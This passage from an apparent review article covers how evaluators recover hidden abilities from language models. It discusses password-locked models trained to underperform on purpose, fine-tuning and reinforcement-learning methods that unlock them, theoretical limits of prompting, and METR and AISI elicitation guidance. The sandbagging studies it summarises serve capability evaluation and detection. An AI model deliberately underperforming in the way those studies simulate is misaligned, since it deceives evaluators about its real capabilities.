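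With q = 0.5, a failure lowers the probability that the model has a hidden ability from 50% to 9% if the method recovers 90% of hidden abilities, but only to 44% if it recovers 20%.

### What brought the ability back

| Method | What the method used | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One-shot prompt, MMLU | One correct example in the prompt | The model stayed locked |
| Fine-tuning, tasks with long answers | One good demonstration | Often recovered most of the ability |
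| Fine-tuning, MMLU | A few hundred correct answers | Recovered most of the ability |
| Fine-tuning on a weaker model's answers | Any number of examples | Recovered part of the ability |
| Reinforcement learning from fairly good attempts | A score for each attempt | Recovered most of the ability on programs and explanations |
| Reinforcement learning from very poor attempts | A score for each attempt | Slow recovery or none |

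On the three tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on 512 demonstrations worked little better than fine-tuning on four. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that MMLU needed more demonstrations because a multiple-choice answer contains less information than a full solution and is easier to memorize. When they used a single demonstration, they trained the model on it at least 256 times. They chose the number of repetitions by test accuracy, so the results may be slightly too favorable.

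The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When the solutions came from Llama-7B, which makes many mistakes, the fine-tuned model did better than Llama-7B but did not reach its own hidden ability.

Reinforcement learning needs no demonstrations, only a way to score the model's attempts. In one version, the model trained for 50 rounds, making 640 attempts in each and training on the best 64. This can't work if the model almost never produces a good attempt. On MATH, the locked model imitated a model that solved very few problems, so it had few correct attempts to train on.

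There is much less evidence on few-shot prompting. Greenblatt and colleagues trained a model to answer MMLU questions badly even after a correct example. Few-shot prompting was therefore not enough to recover the model's ability, but fine-tuning on a few samples usually was. They report no results with more examples in the prompt, and they consider these models a poor fit for testing prompting methods. The experiment shows that a prompt with a correct example can miss an ability that fine-tuning recovers, but it doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary models.

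### From locked models to ordinary failures

Greenblatt and colleagues warn that their results are less informative about ordinary failures than about deliberate underperformance. They had trained the locked models to do the task well when given the password, which may have made good answers unusually easy to elicit. Eliciting an ability from an ordinary model may take many more fine-tuning examples.

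The locks were also somewhat fragile. On two of the four tasks, fine-tuning on a few of the weak model's answers slightly raised accuracy, although those answers contained no better solutions to learn from. The effect was too small to explain the main results, but it suggests that almost any further training could weaken a lock slightly.

Greenblatt and colleagues trained small models from scratch on chains of simple functions to test whether locks added after the original training are especially easy to remove. Given "fn3 fn5" and the input 1 6 1 8, for example, the model had to write 0 9 0 7 after the first function and 0 0 7 9 after the second. Without the password, half of the 32 functions left their input unchanged. Models locked from the start needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as models locked later, though the number was still small.

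*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a later study of models that underperform on purpose, also cautions that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than other such models.

### Eliciting an ability or teaching it

Greenblatt and colleagues knew their models already had the ability, so they could describe their successes as elicitation. When an ordinary model succeeds after fine-tuning, it is unclear whether the training elicited the ability or taught it.

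Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, describe the opposite case, a model that lacked the ability. They trained a single-layer transformer to sort ten digits into ascending order. It never sorted them correctly into descending order, but after fine-tuning it did so 85% of the time. An evaluator who did not know the model's history might have concluded that fine-tuning had revealed a hidden skill.

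One solution to a programming problem can't teach a model to program, so a large improvement after one demonstration points to elicitation. Improvement on kinds of problem the model wasn't trained on also suggests elicitation. Fine-tuning on one area of MATH, such as geometry, unlocked the other areas too, even when each area had its own password. By contrast, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking transferred weakly to the PhysFieldBench tasks left out of its training, which looks more like teaching.

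### Counting what the training examples add

*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, January 2026) proposed a way to measure the difference in bits. Suppose Alice has a set of questions with answers, while Bob has only the questions. They start with identical copies of a model, and Alice sends Bob the answers one at a time. An answer takes few bits to send if the model already assigns it a high probability, and many if it doesn't. After each answer, both train their copies on it in the same way, so later answers should take fewer bits.

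If the model gives the correct answer a probability P, the cost, or loss, is −log₂ P bits. Let ℓᵢ be the loss on answer i before the model trains on it, n the number of answers, and T the average loss on new questions after all training has finished. The excess description length is

EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − nT

The sum is how much Alice had to send, and nT is how much she would have to send for n similar answers using the finished model. The difference estimates how much the model learned about the task in general from the training examples. An evaluator can calculate it from the losses during the first pass through the data and a test at the end.

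Two hypothetical models start by guessing on yes-or-no questions, with a loss of 1 bit per question. After training on 100 questions, both have a loss of 0.1 bits on new ones, which corresponds to a probability of about 93% for the correct answer. Model A reaches that level after one example, while model B improves steadily and reaches it only at the hundredth.

| Quantity in bits | Model A | Model B |
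|---|---|---|
| Loss on the first answer | 1 | 1 |
| Loss on later answers | 0.1 each | falls evenly to 0.1 |
| Total for 100 answers | 10.9 | 55 |
| Cost of 100 answers with the finished model | 10 | 10 |
| Excess description length | 0.9 | 45 |

The two models match in accuracy both before and after training, but A needed less than one bit from the examples and B needed 45. This suggests that training elicited an existing ability in A and taught B a new one. If the answers had been random, each would have taken 1 bit to encode throughout training and new answers would still take 1 bit afterwards, so the excess would be zero however well the model memorized the training answers.

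The definition doesn't set a boundary between eliciting and teaching, and the result depends on the training method. With a very low learning rate, even a model with a hidden ability would improve slowly and have a larger excess. Learning the answer format also adds bits at the start, and Donoway and colleagues treat this as separate from learning the ability. A fair comparison therefore needs the same training method throughout and, ideally, a model that already answers in the right format.

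### Prompts that select and combine skills

Fine-tuning can add an ability because it changes the model's weights. Petrov and colleagues tested what is possible when the weights stay fixed. They used prefix-tuning, which finds the most helpful numbers, rather than words, to insert before the question at every layer. Every text prompt has an equivalent prefix, though many prefixes can't be written as text. So if no prefix of a given length works, no text prompt of that length will either.

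The table gives accuracy with the best learned prefix.

| Skills from the original training | Task for the prefix | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Sort ascending | Sort descending | 0 |
| Sort ascending, sort descending, add 1, add 2 | Sort descending | 90 |
| The same four skills | Sort ascending, then add 1 | 93 |
| The same four skills | Replace each number by how often it occurs | 1 |

The prefix could select a skill the model already had or combine two such skills, but it could not add a new one. The model that failed the counting task had 40 layers, but the task is not inherently hard, since a transformer with two layers can do it.

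Petrov and colleagues explain this through attention. Suppose a layer gives three words in the question 60%, 30% and 10% of its attention. If a prefix takes half of the total, the words get 30%, 15% and 5%. Their proportions stay the same, so the prefix can't make the layer focus on a different word.

That argument holds exactly for one layer with a fixed input, but a prefix changes the next layer's input, as Petrov and colleagues acknowledge and *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) notes. In experiments on larger language models, *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) found that prefixes changed attention patterns considerably and still performed badly. Fixed attention is therefore probably not the main reason prefixes fail in large models.

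Combining skills can also go a long way when a model writes out its steps, as Codex did with the algorithmic prompt for addition.

### Universal prompts and a pair of coins

Some theorems show that a prompt can make some transformer produce any output, but an evaluator needs to know what one particular model can do. Petrov and colleagues prove that a transformer exists in which one inserted vector can produce any chosen output, but they design the transformer's weights for this purpose, and the vector contains a table of the answers. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) shows that when the weights of a single-layer transformer are fixed, there are datasets that no learned prompt can make it reproduce.

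Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, give an example in which the limits don't depend on attention. They trained networks to predict flips of coins whose probability of heads could be anything from 0 to 1. After n flips with h heads, the best prediction for the next flip is

probability of heads = (h + 1) / (n + 2)

A prompt can adapt this predictor to a coin that lands heads 20% of the time. After 100 flips with 20 heads, it predicts heads with probability 21/102, or about 0.21.

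Now suppose the coin lands heads either 20% or 80% of the time, with equal chances. After five heads in a row, the ideal predicted probability of another head is 0.80, because the coin is almost certainly the 80% one. Without a prompt, the original predictor gives 0.86. A prompt with 50 heads and 50 tails lowers this to 0.52, because the predictor now treats the coin as fair. Genewein and colleagues found that even learned prefixes could not make the predictor optimal for this pair of coins, but fine-tuning could.

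They draw a similar limit for tasks that require behavior unlike anything in the original training. But they note that it is hard to say what counts as sufficiently new for a large language model, since nobody can easily list every skill the model has learned.

### Long answers and 90 AIME problems

The most recent theory concerns prompts made of actual text. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, September 2026) proved that deciding whether a suitable prompt exists for a given transformer and task is NP-complete. Checking a proposed prompt is easy, but no known method can always quickly find a suitable one or show that none exists. The proof concerns the worst case, so searching may still work well for a particular model.

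Another theorem covers prompts that are short compared with the answer. Let a prompt have at most c × (answer length)ᵈ tokens, where d is less than 1. With c = 1 and d = 0.5, a 10,000-token answer allows a 100-token prompt. For any fixed transformer and any small number ε, once the answer is long enough,

|average loss per token with the prompt − average loss per token without it| ≤ ε

The prompt makes up a smaller share of the text as the answer grows. Yu and colleagues conclude that a short prompt will probably not help a model that can't solve a task with long answers.

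That conclusion is stronger than the inequality supports. An average change in loss of 0.01 per token adds up to 10 over 1,000 tokens, measured with natural logarithms, which can make the whole answer about 22,000 times more likely. The theorem also concerns the loss on one reference answer, whereas a prompt can lead the model to a different correct solution. And it doesn't establish how long an answer must be before the limit applies to a real model.

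Yu and colleagues prove that when a prompt is much longer than the answer, a model will treat different questions almost alike if they have the same length and the same last token. The gains from many-shot prompting suggest that prompts with hundreds of demonstrations are often still too short for this to happen.

They tested these ideas on 90 AIME problems from 2023 to 2025. The short prompt was a one-sentence request for a strict step-by-step proof. The medium prompt was a hint taken from the problem's solution and about a tenth as long. The long prompt contained the hints for all 90 problems. The table shows the number of problems solved on a single attempt.

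| Prompt | Qwen-7B | Qwen-14B | LLaMA-70B | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 19 | 30 | 59 |
| One general sentence | 12 | 19 | 30 | 59 |
| Hint for this problem | 42 | 72 | 75 | 84 |
| All 90 hints | 30 | 61 | 59 | 77 |

The results fit the theory but are a weak test of it, because the prompts differ in content as well as length. One hint, for a problem about logarithms, is to turn the equations into a linear system and solve it. This supplies the main idea, so it would probably help more than an irrelevant passage of the same length.

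None of the prompts was a set of ordinary demonstrations. The long prompt comes closest, since 89 of its hints are for other problems, but it also includes the hint for the problem being solved. Removing that hint would show whether ideas from other problems help. The failures without hints are not fixed limits either, since GPT-OSS-120B solved 76 of the 90 problems without any prompt when given ten attempts at each.

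### What METR and AISI ask of evaluators

Theory can't tell an evaluator when to stop trying prompts, so published guidance relies on procedure and judgment. METR (2024), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, divides failures into three kinds:

- spurious failures, which have an easy fix that works on nearly all tasks, such as a formatting error or a bug that cuts off the instructions
- real failures, which have no obvious fix, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult concept
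- tradeoffs, which have an easy fix that may cause trouble on other tasks, such as checking every step so carefully that the model runs out of tokens

Evaluators should fix spurious failures, including those in the final test. For real failures, they should try to improve the model on separate development tasks, then leave any failures that remain in the final test. They may treat tradeoffs like either kind of failure. METR also allows evaluators to count a run with a spurious failure as a success. That is reasonable when the aim is to avoid underestimating a dangerous model, but for a claim about reasoning it is better to fix the problem and rerun the test.

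METR treats low scores on relatively easy tasks as a warning that the elicitation may have failed. It suggests testing the whole procedure on a password-locked model to see whether the evaluator's methods can find a hidden ability. Evaluators should also read every final run that fell short of the best score and explain what went wrong.

Finally, METR asks evaluators to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. Ideally, another team then tries to do so. The declaration covers only what the evaluators know, so it is much weaker than a claim that the model lacks the ability. METR released these recommendations in a beta version, numbered 0.1, and describes them as reasoned guesses that it had not yet tested.

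The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) summarizes a checklist for its own researchers in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*. They should set a baseline, run a pilot study, keep test material out of development, and fix egregious failures. They should also try every prompting technique that could help, including chain of thought, and report negative results as well as positive ones. AISI warns in *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* that software bugs can affect pass rates, which is another reason to read the transcripts.

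More recent guidance gives more weight to computing resources. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the limit on an agent's computation changes both its measured ability and the difficulty of the tasks it can solve. In a July 2026 note on metrics, METR (2026) suggests that a plain score is enough if extra spending barely changes it, but that evaluators need a measure that accounts for spending if the score is still rising. A report that a model failed on the hardest problems should therefore include the model's scores at several thinking budgets.
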